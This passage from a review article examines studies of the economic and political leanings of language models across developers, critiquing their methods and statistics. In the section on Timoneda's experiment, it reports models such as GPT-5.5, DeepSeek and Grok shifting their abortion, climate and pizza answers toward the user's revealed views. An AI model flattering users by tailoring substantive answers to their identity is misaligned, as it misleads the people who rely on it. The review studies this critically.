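Unemployment had the largest effect in all five models. For both OpenAI and Anthropic, this effect was much greater in the larger model, at 36.1 points for GPT-4o and 17.5 for GPT-4o mini, and 41.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.1 for Haiku. The average effect was almost the same for the two developers, at 26.8 points for OpenAI and 26.9 for Anthropic.

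A study with only one model per developer could have suggested that Anthropic's models give unemployment more than twice as much weight as OpenAI's (if it compared Sonnet with GPT-4o mini) or only a third as much (if it compared Haiku with GPT-4o).

Some of the difference between large and small models comes from how much of the scale they use. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 28.8 points and GPT-4o mini's only 16.2, so most of GPT-4o's weights are larger. Dividing the unemployment weight by the sum of all seven weights, ignoring their signs, corrects for this. Unemployment then accounts for 24% of the total for GPT-4o mini, 30% for GPT-4o, 27% for Haiku and 52% for Sonnet. OpenAI's two models look fairly similar, but Sonnet still gives unemployment about twice the share that Haiku does.

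The developers' averages differ on the other outcomes. Environmental harm reduced support by an average of 17.0 points for OpenAI's models and 8.6 for Anthropic's, and high public debt reduced it by 13.3 and 6.3 points, respectively. On every outcome except unemployment and growth, both Anthropic models reacted less than both OpenAI models. That could be a house effect, but four models can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a permutation test on any one outcome could not give a p-value below 1/3. The outcomes are also not independent tests, because a model that uses a narrow range of the scale will have small weights on most of them.

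These figures come from the paper's first version (July 2025), in which growth was the least important outcome in most scenarios. The abstract of the December 2025 revision instead lists high growth among the models' strong preferences, alongside low unemployment and low inequality. The small effect in the first version may be partly due to its design. Chupilkin's original question set growth at either 2 or 0.5 percentage points above the baseline forecast, so neither level was a loss. The revision reports that the models show loss aversion, reacting more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size.

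Chupilkin describes the models' priorities as left of centre because they give more weight to jobs and equality than to inflation and debt. But no economists or members of the public rated the same forecasts, so there is no human group to compare the models with. The weights also depend on the size of the changes. A forecast of 15% inflation would presumably have reduced support more than one of 5%. Wanting low unemployment is not in itself intervention-leaning, because many supporters of free markets want it too but disagree with supporters of intervention about how to achieve it.

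### Concern for equality in other tasks

Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) had models play dictator games as the player who decides how to divide a sum of money. Most models favoured equal splits, and their estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than people typically show in such experiments. This aversion was easy to change, for example by rewording the prompt to hide the social setting.

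Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, found nearly the opposite. In their simulation, a model assigned question-answering and mathematics tasks to 12 smaller models of differing ability. Giving most of the work to the best ones produced more correct answers for the cost but divided the work less equally. Most of the 20 models they tested favoured efficiency and accepted severe inequality. This doesn't contradict Chupilkin's results, because the models were dividing work among programs, but it suggests that a model that favours equality in one task may not do so in another.

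Unusually, this simulation includes several models from some developers. It scores fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one recipient gets them all. OpenAI's six models scored between 0.415 and 0.491, and DeepSeek's three between 0.523 and 0.594. For the 16 models from developers with at least two models in the simulation, the intraclass correlation works out at about 0.59, and differences between developers this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time (F = 5.38).

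This apparent house effect may not reflect a difference in values. Random task assignment scored 0.817 for fairness, higher than any model, so a model that is poor at identifying the best recipients will also look fair. Grok 4 had one of the highest fairness scores, 0.619, but its efficiency was 34.9, barely above the 33.8 from random assignment. Developers' models could therefore differ in how well they judge ability, how much weight they give to equality, or both.

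Even a carefully measured preference may depend on the prompt. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated attitudes to risk by having 12 models choose between investment portfolios. The models rejected options that were worse in every respect, and all were averse to risk, but their estimated preferences changed with the prompt. Chupilkin's experiment varied the forecast and the policy but used the same style of prompt throughout, so it cannot show whether the weights would change under a different one.

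### Predicting the results of published studies

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested models' causal predictions rather than their priorities. They started from the EconCausal collection, which contains 10,490 cause-and-effect findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each item names a cause and an outcome, describes the setting, and records the study's result as an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed effect. The model receives everything except the result, which it has to predict.

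To find contested items, Lee and colleagues used four models (a GPT, a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok) to predict which result an intervention-leaning side and a market-leaning side would each expect, without showing them the actual result. An item counted as contested if the models' majority answers for the two sides differed, which happened for 1,056 items. The actual result matched one side's expectation on 878 of these, with 507 matching the intervention side ("intervention-truth" items) and 371 the market side ("market-truth" items). Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications, and one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%.

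Suppose an item asks how a minimum wage increase affected employment in a region. The market side expects a decrease, and the intervention side expects no significant effect. If the study found a decrease, the item is market-truth. A model that predicts a decrease is right, one that predicts no effect makes an intervention-leaning error, and one that predicts an increase makes an error that matches neither side. If the study found no effect, the item is intervention-truth, and predicting a decrease is a market-leaning error.

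Lee and colleagues summarise a model's results with two measures:

accuracy gap = accuracy on intervention-truth items − accuracy on market-truth items

directional error score = 100 × (intervention-leaning errors − market-leaning errors) / all errors

For example, a model that correctly answers 70 of 100 intervention-truth items and 60 of 100 market-truth items has an accuracy gap of +10 percentage points. If 36 of its 70 errors lean towards intervention, 24 lean towards markets and 10 match neither side, its directional error score is 100 × (36 − 24)/70, or about +17.

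Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate on intervention-truth items than on market-truth items. The average gap was 8.5 points for closed models, whose weights are private, and 14.2 points for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The other three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, had slightly negative gaps. A single model's gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so none of these three was clearly more accurate on market-truth items.

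To check whether market-truth items were simply harder, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every item from 1 to 5, then matched items from the two sides by subject and difficulty. Matching left 352 items on each side and reduced the average gap only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. The check is imperfect because GPT-5 mini was also one of the models under test and saw the correct result when it rated each item. If market-side results ran against the model's bias, it may have rated those items as harder, and matching would then have removed some of the bias the check was meant to isolate.

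The gap also persisted when the researchers changed the prompt. When they retested 16 of the models with five alternative prompts, the average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones. Showing the models an example of a finding that favoured one side did not reliably remove the gap either. The averages across prompts varied much less than the early political compass scores, though individual models could still have moved in opposite directions.

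The gap was 20.2 points in healthcare, 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, and only 1.0 in trade. The trade estimate is rough because it is based on only 38 contested items. Still, a uniform lean towards intervention across subjects would not produce such different gaps.

### Developer, size and release date

Grouping the models by developer appears to produce a clear ranking. The table gives the accuracy gaps in percentage points.

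| Developer | Gaps of its models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 8B +20.3, Qwen3 14B +16.4, Qwen3 32B +15.0 | +17.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini +17.2, GPT-4o +13.6, GPT-5 nano +13.7, GPT-5 mini +9.7, GPT-5.2 +10.2 | +12.9 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B +9.3, Llama 3.2 1B +9.3, Llama 3.2 3B +11.4, Llama 3.3 70B +17.3 | +11.8 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini +16.6, Grok 3 +9.2, Grok 4.1 Fast +1.6 | +9.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash +9.8, Gemini 3 Flash −0.4 | +4.7 |
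| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 +12.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 −0.9, Claude Opus 4.6 −3.3 | +2.9 |

Anthropic has the smallest average gap, but its models range from +12.8 to −3.3, a 16-point range that is wider than the difference between any two developers' averages. Across all 20 models, the intraclass correlation is about 0.36, and differences between developers this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (F = 2.86). This is some evidence of a house effect, just short of the usual significance threshold, but the calculation assumes that the models differ only in their developer.

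The models also differ in age. At OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest models generally have smaller gaps than the oldest, and Lee and colleagues see the same trend across the whole study. Anthropic's average comes from three recent models, while OpenAI's includes the much older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Anthropic's average might have been higher if the study had included its models from the same period. Meta is an exception, since the newest of its four models, Llama 3.3 70B, has the largest gap.

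Model size is another confounder, because it varies along with the developer and could produce the same pattern. The gap shrinks from Alibaba's smallest model to its largest and is smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini, but at Meta it grows with size. Haiku 4.5 is both smaller and slightly older than Anthropic's other two models, so the data can't show whether size or age explains its much larger gap. The National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that answers to experiments on human economic biases also changed as models became larger or more advanced, so the problem isn't specific to this test.

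Comparing models of similar size and age is fairer. Among small models from the second half of 2025, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 (+12.8) lies between OpenAI's GPT-5 nano (+13.7) and GPT-5 mini (+9.7), which gives no sign of a difference between the developers. Among larger models released a few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (+10.2) is 11 points above Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 13.5 above its Opus 4.6. This gap may reflect a real difference between the two companies' larger models, but the comparison includes only one OpenAI model, so the gap could be specific to GPT-5.2.

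With enough models, researchers could use a regression to estimate score differences between developers while controlling for model size and release date. Twenty models from six developers are too few to do this reliably. Developers also seldom publish the sizes of closed models, so researchers would have to use price or product tier instead. It would be better to plan the comparison in advance, with a small and a large model from each developer in each of several periods.

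### The answer key

An accuracy gap between intervention-truth and market-truth items does not by itself prove ideological bias, because 58% of the 878 items are intervention-truth. For example, a model could make 150 market-leaning errors and 150 intervention-leaning ones, favouring neither side overall. The market-leaning errors would all fall on the 507 intervention-truth items, so the model would get 70.4% of those right. The intervention-leaning errors would all fall on the 371 market-truth items, so it would get 59.6% of those right, a gap of 10.8 points.

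The actual averages across the 20 models were close to these figures, at 70.3% and 59.8%. When the models' answers matched one of the two sides, they chose the intervention side 59.5% of the time, only slightly more often than it was correct. A forecaster unsure about a case does well to lean towards the more common result, and much of the average gap could come from models doing this. Matching items by difficulty doesn't rule this out, because the models answered each item separately, before the researchers selected which items to analyse.

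The directional error score has the opposite problem. A model that was equally accurate on both kinds of item would usually have a negative score, because it has 507 chances to make a market-leaning error and only 371 to make an intervention-leaning one. This probably explains why only 15 of the 20 models had positive scores on the full set, but 18 did on the matched set, which has equal numbers of both kinds. Opus 4.6's score of −10.2 on the full set is therefore weak evidence of a market lean.

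The gap still matters to users because the models give wrong answers more often when a policy's real effect is the one the market side expects than when it is the one the other side expects. The models' lean is a reasonable expectation if the published findings represent the true effects of policies, and a mistake otherwise.

Publication bias may skew the answer key, because researchers choose which policies to study and journals may prefer some results to others. If studies showing that a government programme works are easier to publish than studies showing that it fails, the key will contain too many intervention-truth items, where the recorded result is the one the intervention side expects. Models that learned from those papers would share the error, and the test would score their wrong answers as correct. The bias could also run the other way. If journals prefer statistically significant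 results, they will publish too few studies that find no effect, and in minimum wage research the intervention side often expects no effect.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key may be skewed. They added a control for whether each study found an increase, a decrease or something else to a regression that adjusted for model, subject and difficulty. The estimated advantage of intervention-truth items fell by 11%, leaving the odds of a correct answer about 50% higher than on market-truth items. The control addresses the possibility that models predict some kinds of result more easily, but an analysis of published findings alone cannot show what unpublished studies would have added.

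The answer key's flaws won't cancel out between developers if some models are more accurate about the research than others. A model that is less certain of a finding may rely more on its general expectations, which could widen its gap. The three most accurate models on contested items, Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all had gaps close to zero, and accuracy on these items had a correlation of about −0.53 with the gap across the 20 models. Part of the apparent difference between developers may therefore reflect knowledge of the research rather than ideology. But knowledge can't explain all of it, because Grok 3 mini was the fourth most accurate and had a gap of 16.6 points.

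### Choosing between capitalist and socialist articles

In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had models judge their own writing. Seven small open models, each from a different developer, wrote two articles per headline for 1,048 economic news headlines, one as a socialist journalist and one as a capitalist journalist. Each model then saw its two articles in random order, without being told how they had been produced, and chose the one it preferred.

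Alibaba's Qwen chose the socialist article 67% of the time, and GLM, from a group at Tsinghua University, chose it 59% of the time. The other five models chose it between 45% and 54% of the time. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that Qwen and GLM, both Chinese models, may reflect the ideology of the region where their developers are based.

The pattern became much weaker when the models could also choose a neutral article on the same headline. The table shows the results for the two Chinese models and for Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral. The last column excludes neutral choices so it can be compared with the first.

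| Model | Socialist share, two options | Socialist, three options | Capitalist, three options | Neutral, three options | Socialist share of non-neutral choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 67% | 35% | 27% | 38% | 56% |
| GLM | 59% | 45% | 28% | 27% | 62% |
| Mistral | 49% | 41% | 32% | 27% | 56% |

With a neutral article added, Qwen chose that article most often, and its share of socialist choices fell below Mistral's. A third option inevitably takes some choices from the other two, but if it had taken them proportionally, Qwen would still have chosen the socialist article about twice as often as the capitalist one. Instead, Qwen's ratio fell to 1.3, about the same as Mistral's, which had risen from just under 1. GLM still leaned furthest towards the socialist articles.

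Economists use the term "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for the assumption that adding an option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the existing ones. Buchanan and Foster found that the models in their portfolio experiment violated it too. A forced choice between two extremes can therefore exaggerate a difference that almost disappears when a moderate answer is available. The version with three options is more realistic, because most people who ask an assistant about economic policy don't restrict it to a capitalist or a socialist answer.

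Qwen's and GLM's preferences were more balanced when the instruction to be a socialist or capitalist journalist was in the system prompt instead of the user's request. Qwen's choices also changed considerably when it was asked which article was less biased instead of which it preferred.

Each model judged only its own articles, so Qwen may have preferred its socialist articles because they were better written than its capitalist ones, not because it favors socialism. Human readers who didn't know the instructions identified the intended perspective of 74% of Qwen's articles and 80% of GLM's, so some articles may not have expressed the perspective clearly. Having every model judge the same set of articles would separate a model's preferences from its writing skill. The headlines are also a poor sample of economic policy. One was "How to Focus in a Manic Market", and Kennedy and colleagues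 classed only 51 of the 1,048 headlines as political.

The evidence for a national pattern is weak. If the seven models' order were random, the two Chinese models would take the top two places about 5% of the time. The test also included only one small model from each developer, so the result may not apply to either Chinese developer's other models. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, found no such pattern when four models divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 72 categories. The most similar pair were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and China's DeepSeek-V3, whose allocations for Spain had a correlation of 0.99. GPT-4o's correlation with Claude was 0.80.

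The models did differ on particular items. Claude gave pensions 25.6% of the Spanish budget, DeepSeek 16.4% and GPT-4o 7.9%, all far below the 40–45% typical of European social spending. But the list of categories may have influenced these figures. Only five of the 72 categories concerned older people, so a model that divided the money equally would have given those five 6.9%, close to GPT-4o's figure. Equal division would also have given housing 9.7%, against an actual share of about 2%, which could explain why the models appeared to favour housing. The significance tests also overstate the evidence. With six answers per model, the test statistic could not exceed 21.6, but Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report values as high as 49.5. They seem to have counted the categories within each answer as separate observations.

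## Rating what models write and how deployed assistants behave

People ask an assistant whether tariffs are a good idea, or for help with a letter about rent control, but rarely how strongly it agrees with a statement on a four-point scale. Its written reply may recommend a policy, set out arguments on both sides or decline to take a position, and a political questionnaire can't record most of this. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thinks quizzes don't resemble the way people use these tools. It is therefore hard to know how far a slant measured by quiz appears in the replies people get.

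A questionnaire score follows directly from the option the model picked, but free text has to be interpreted. A person or another model must judge which way an essay on rent control leans, and the rater's errors become part of the score. As with the flaws in questionnaires, these errors cancel out between developers only if they affect all the models alike. They won't cancel out if the rater mistakes a confident tone for a political slant and one developer's models write more confidently than another's.

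### What American readers perceive

Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford studied slant, the political direction that readers perceive in a written answer. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, two at a time, to 10,007 Americans. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the readers judged which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then in which direction. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments in total, or 18 per person.

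Fox Business gives the results for two of the models. OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where negative means towards the Democrats. If each judgment counts as −1 for a Democratic slant, +1 for a Republican slant and 0 for neither, the share of judgments that found a Democratic slant was 17 percentage points higher than the share that found a Republican one. Readers perceived a Democratic slant on 27 of the 30 topics and no slant on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and readers perceived a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and no slant on 21.

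Harrison also reports averages by company. Readers saw the strongest left-leaning slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. They saw the second strongest in the models from xAI, Elon Musk's company. The averages for Google and DeepSeek did not differ significantly from neutral.

The study covers 24 models from eight companies, an average of three per company, which is better than most work in this field. But a company's average score can be high because all its models score high or because one does, and even 180,126 judgments can't make up for having so few models per company.

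A second round of ratings suggests that the order of developers depends partly on which model releases are tested. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports results for the major models available in late summer 2025. xAI's Grok was rated the most left-slanted, a position OpenAI had held months earlier. Google's Gemini was again the least left-slanted, and was the only major model that readers did not see as noticeably left-leaning.

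The readers' own politics also affect the scores. In the first round, Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans thought it was stronger. In the second round, Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models in Hall's comparison. A sample with more Republicans would therefore have shifted most of the models' scores further left, so the zero point depends on whom the researchers recruit. The gaps between companies depend less on recruitment, because the same people judged all of them. They would be distorted only if Republicans and Democrats disagreed about which company's models lean further.

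Readers judged slant, not accuracy, and Hall accepts that an answer people find neutral may be factually wrong. For example, tariffs were one of the 30 topics, and a reader who associates criticism of tariffs with Democrats could mark an accurate summary of the Clark Center panel's view as slanted.

Tariffs also show why party slant is a poor measure of economic lean. Opposing tariffs is currently the Democratic position in the United States, but it is market-leaning. Democrats also oppose school vouchers, another of the study's topics, and that position is intervention-leaning. A model that took the Democratic side on both would look strongly slanted in this study, yet its two answers would roughly cancel out on a scale from intervention to markets. The study's ranking of companies is therefore not a ranking on economic policy. To produce one, researchers would have to take the scores topic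 by topic and reverse the sign for tariffs.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral. Readers perceived less slant in the new answers and rated them as better. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". In the second round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant higher in quality than slanted answers, even those slanted their own way.

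If a one-sentence instruction removes much of the slant, some of the difference between companies may come from how readily their models take sides by default. A company could change that by adding the same sentence to its system prompt. Repeating the comparison with the neutral instruction would show how much of the gap remains. As Harrison points out, though, neutrality can favour the status quo. For example, an answer that balances every argument about raising the minimum wage gives the reader little reason to support an increase.

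### When another model does the grading

Surveys on this scale are too expensive to repeat for every new release, so most studies use a language model to grade the texts, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they test their own models for bias. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) asked models to write thousands of policy recommendations for the United States, on topics including Social Security and Medicare. Rozado then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. By these labels, all the conversational models wrote mostly left-leaning recommendations. Base models did too, but by a smaller margin.

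Because GPT-4o mini was the only grader, the study cannot show how much the results depend on the choice of grader. Rozado included one model trained to lean left and one trained to lean right, and the grader mostly placed them on the correct sides. But comparing developers requires judging which of two moderate assistants is slightly further left, which is much harder than telling a left-wing model from a right-wing one.

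Graders can make more errors in one political direction than the other. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles by political leaning, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They recognised 19.2% of far-left articles and 2.0% of far-right articles. A model's own position on political questionnaires did not significantly predict its mistakes, so researchers can't fix these uneven errors by choosing a grader that scores near the centre of the political compass.

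Hall reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from how Americans see the same text. Grimmer told Fox Business that models can write more neutrally when asked but can't assess bias the way the study's respondents could.

Adding a second grader helps, but agreement between graders can give false confidence. Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to score answers to political questions from 0 to 10, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. On a sample of 700 classifications, the models' scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with a human coder's, although 78% were within one point. Some of the disagreement with the human coder will come from the coder's own inconsistency. The rest is error that the two models share, which comparing them with each other can't reveal. Hardy and Kim found similar shared errors when models rated mathematics lessons.

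Rozado's study also used a method that needs no grader, which counts two-word phrases that members of one party in Congress use much more often than members of the other. Several are about economics, such as "minimum wage" for Democrats and "balanced budget", "tax increases", "government spending" and "job creators" for Republicans. Every conversational model's language was closer to the Democrats'. As a check, Rozado counted the same phrases in a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias.

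The method works for newspapers, but it measures vocabulary, not opinion. An essay against raising the minimum wage will use the phrase "minimum wage" about as often as an essay in favour. The zero point is also doubtful, because the model trained to lean right used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English.

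Rozado averaged these two measures with two others: the models' tone towards politicians and journalists, and their scores on three political questionnaires. The averages rank 20 conversational models from least to most slanted, all of them left of centre. The table shows the developers with more than one model.

| Developer | Ranks of its models (1 = least slanted) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
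| Mistral | 3, 7 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 6, 8, 13 | 9 |
| Meta | 4, 9, 11, 12, 14 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 10, 15, 17 | 14 |
| Google | 1, 16, 19, 20 | 14 |

Google made both the least slanted model, the small Gemma 1.1 2B, and the two most slanted, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For these 17 models, the calculation from the worked example gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.08, and differences between developers this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (F = 1.29). Knowing a model's developer therefore helped little in predicting its rank. Rozado cautions that a different mixture of methods might have produced a different ranking. The ranking is also based on an average of policy advice, vocabulary, tone towards politicians and quiz answers, so it can't show how a model leans on economics specifically.

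### Thirty words or a full answer

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put 30 political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
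|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social media company, advertises Arya as built on conservative principles, so a company's description of its model is a poor guide to what the model writes. With 30 questions, each share has a standard error of up to nine percentage points, and Claude and Grok differ by only one answer. The gap between OpenAI and Google is far too large to be due to chance.

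Some of the questions were about economic policy, including taxes, health care, tariffs and labour unions, but there were too few to give each model a separate economic score. GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone.

The *Post*'s test gave models the unusual instruction to answer in no more than 30 words, in language suitable for a 14-year-old. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique of the test, repeated it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar results under the same instructions. The critique then removed the word limit, followed by the rest of the system prompt. Next, it dropped questions that don't really divide Americans, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources, and kept only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning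 answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Finally, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic graded the answers again by two stricter standards. The figures are percentages of each model's answers.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Only left-leaning arguments* | | | |
| The *Post*'s original test | 80.0 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
| No word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 | 45.3 |
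| No system prompt | 34.0 | 9.3 | 24.7 |
| No system prompt, divisive questions only | 15.8 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| *Stricter grading of the divisive questions* | | | |
| Any preference for the left-leaning side | 72.6 | 29.5 | 43.1 |
| Left of centre overall | 67.4 | 15.8 | 51.6 |

The author concludes that the *Post* greatly exaggerated the bias. That is fair for one-sided answers, since both models usually presented both sides when they had room. But an answer can present both sides and still favour one. Under the stricter grading, most of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left, though only 10.5% were solidly left-wing.

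The last column matters most for comparing developers. GPT-5.5 leaned further left than Claude in every row, so the direction of the gap is fairly robust. The gap ranges from 16 to 52 percentage points, and the two extremes come from the same kind of answers to the same questions, graded by different standards. A single figure for the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore mean little without the grading rule. The test included only one model from each company, so the gap could also be specific to these two releases.

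Even seemingly harmless instructions may matter. The *Post*'s prompt told the models not to give "the essay" a title. When the author tested each sentence of the prompt separately, this instruction appeared to have more effect than the reading-level instruction, perhaps because the word "essay" prompts a one-sided argument, though the difference was within the margin of error.

One grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched 178 of the *Post*'s 180 labels, but another, Claude Fable 5, agreed with only 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial judgments. Most of the disagreements were over borderline cases, in which a longer answer mentioned a right-leaning argument without giving it much weight. Fable 5 tended to count such answers as presenting both sides.

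The author also objects to treating doubts about tariffs as left-wing, since there is plenty of evidence that tariffs do harm and most Republicans used to cite it. The study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall has the same problem. A grader who codes both opposition to tariffs and support for wealth taxes as left-leaning is measuring agreement with today's Democrats, which tells us little about a preference for markets or government.

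Newer studies address some of these problems. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) had eight models write about 28 debate topics, nine of them economic, under six length conditions. Each model answered five times for each topic and condition, which gave 6,720 texts. The paper separately scores, roughly, which arguments a model includes (coverage), which it emphasises (priority) and how fully it develops them (elaboration). A model that always mentions the case against rent control, but only in a closing half-sentence, would score well on coverage and badly on priority and elaboration. Google is the only developer with two models in the group, so the design can't separate the other developers' effects from those of their individual models.

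Lim and Röttger (2026) created 36,000 realistic writing requests on 60 American and Chinese political issues and gave them to models from both countries in both English and Chinese. This separates the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the language. In *Clash of Languages*, language explained far more of the variation than the model did.

### Whom an assistant answers

In all these studies, the model receives a question with no information about the person asking. Real users reveal things about themselves, and an assistant can change its answer or decline to give one in response. Timoneda's experiment measured both. In 7,500 conversations with models from six developers, a scripted user revealed a political identity while chatting about a topic, then asked a direct question and pressed twice for a clear answer. The scripts were otherwise identical, and each combination of model,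 topic and identity had 50 conversations.

The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza; none was economic. Graders scored answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that declined to take a position, or described both sides without endorsing either, counted as a refusal.

| Model | Share of abortion answers that were refusals | Lowest and highest average score across user groups |
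|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | Very few answers outside one group |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 100% | No answers |

The models differed as much in which users they answered as in what they said. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and shifted towards the user's view, though it gave strong conservatives a compromise rather than an anti-abortion answer. DeepSeek's model usually refused, but when it answered, its position shifted across almost the whole scale. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else.

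Timoneda points out that an average would hide most of this. If refusals count as 5, a model that refuses every question, one that gives everyone the same balanced answer and one that tells each side what it wants to hear could all average 5. A user would have a very different experience with each.

All six models, including Gemma, moved towards the user's taste on the pizza question, so they can adapt to the user even if they don't do so on abortion. On climate change, four of the six gave almost the same answer to sceptics as to everyone else. Grok averaged 9.64 out of 10 (the scientific consensus) when given no information about the user, but 6.78 for strong sceptics. Gemma kept to the consensus but declined to take a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics.

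Economic policy has both kinds of question. "Will this tariff raise prices?" is closer to the climate question, and "Should we have this tariff?" is closer to the one on abortion. A model might answer the first and refuse the second, or change its forecast to suit a user who supports tariffs. We can't tell which from Timoneda's results, because behaviour on one contested topic did not reliably carry over to another. Claude declined to take a position on Catalan independence with almost all users. DeepSeek's model usually withheld its own view on abortion but gave one on Catalan independence to most users. Only the OpenAI, Google and Mistral models behaved similarly on both topics.

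A user's earlier statements about a different subject can also affect a model's answers. When the user asked about access to guns after the abortion questions, Grok's answers depended on the view of abortion the user had expressed, while the other models' answers did not. An audit of economic answers would therefore need to vary the preceding conversation, even when it is unrelated to economics.

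Timoneda attributes the differences to developers' choices about when answering is worth the risk. That is reasonable, but the study included only one model from most developers. xAI is the exception, because Timoneda had put the abortion scripts to Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 mostly answered liberals, and only when pressed a second time. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives, so it accommodated both sides. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives, averaging 3.58 for moderate and 0.83 for strong ones, but no longer accommodated liberals. Its answers to strong liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed.

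Almost none of this is visible in the overall averages. Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72 when refusals are scored as 5. The comparison has weaknesses, since Timoneda did not plan it in advance and only one model graded the answers. It also can't show whether xAI intended the change.

Google has the most consistent record. Readers saw little slant in its models in both rounds of the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers to the *Washington Post* and hardly ever agreed to vote in Barmettler's main referendum test, and Gemma discussed both sides of the abortion debate without taking one. This looks like a real developer effect because it appears in different models and studies over more than a year, but it seems to affect whether the models take sides, not which side they favour. Google's models were among the furthest left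 on the political compass test, and Gemini 1.5 was at the most slanted end of Rozado's ranking, so Google may have made its models more reticent only later.

Timoneda reached the closed models through their developers' programming interfaces and ran the open ones on local computers. The results are closer to everyday use than questionnaire answers are, but they may not match what people see in the consumer apps, which may add other standing instructions, search results or memories of earlier chats.

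### How refusals can create or hide a gap

Timoneda and the *Post* differ on how to rate an answer that sets out both sides of the abortion debate without choosing one. One study counts it as a refusal and the other as a good example of balance. Many studies leave refusals out, which can badly distort a comparison of developers.

Suppose assistants from developers A and B each receive 100 economic policy questions, 50 on welfare and 50 on trade. Graders score the answers from 0 (most market-leaning) to 100 (most intervention-leaning). A's assistant answers every question, scoring 70 on each welfare question and 30 on each trade question, for an average of 50.

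In the first case, B's assistant would give exactly the same answers as A's, but it refuses 40 of the trade questions. Without the refusals, its average is:

(50 × 70 + 10 × 30) / 60 = 63.3

B appears to be 13 points more intervention-leaning than A, although their assistants agree on every question that both of them answer.

In the second case, B's assistant really does lean further towards intervention, by ten points on every question. It would score 80 on welfare and 40 on trade, but it refuses 35 of the welfare questions and five of the trade questions. Its average is:

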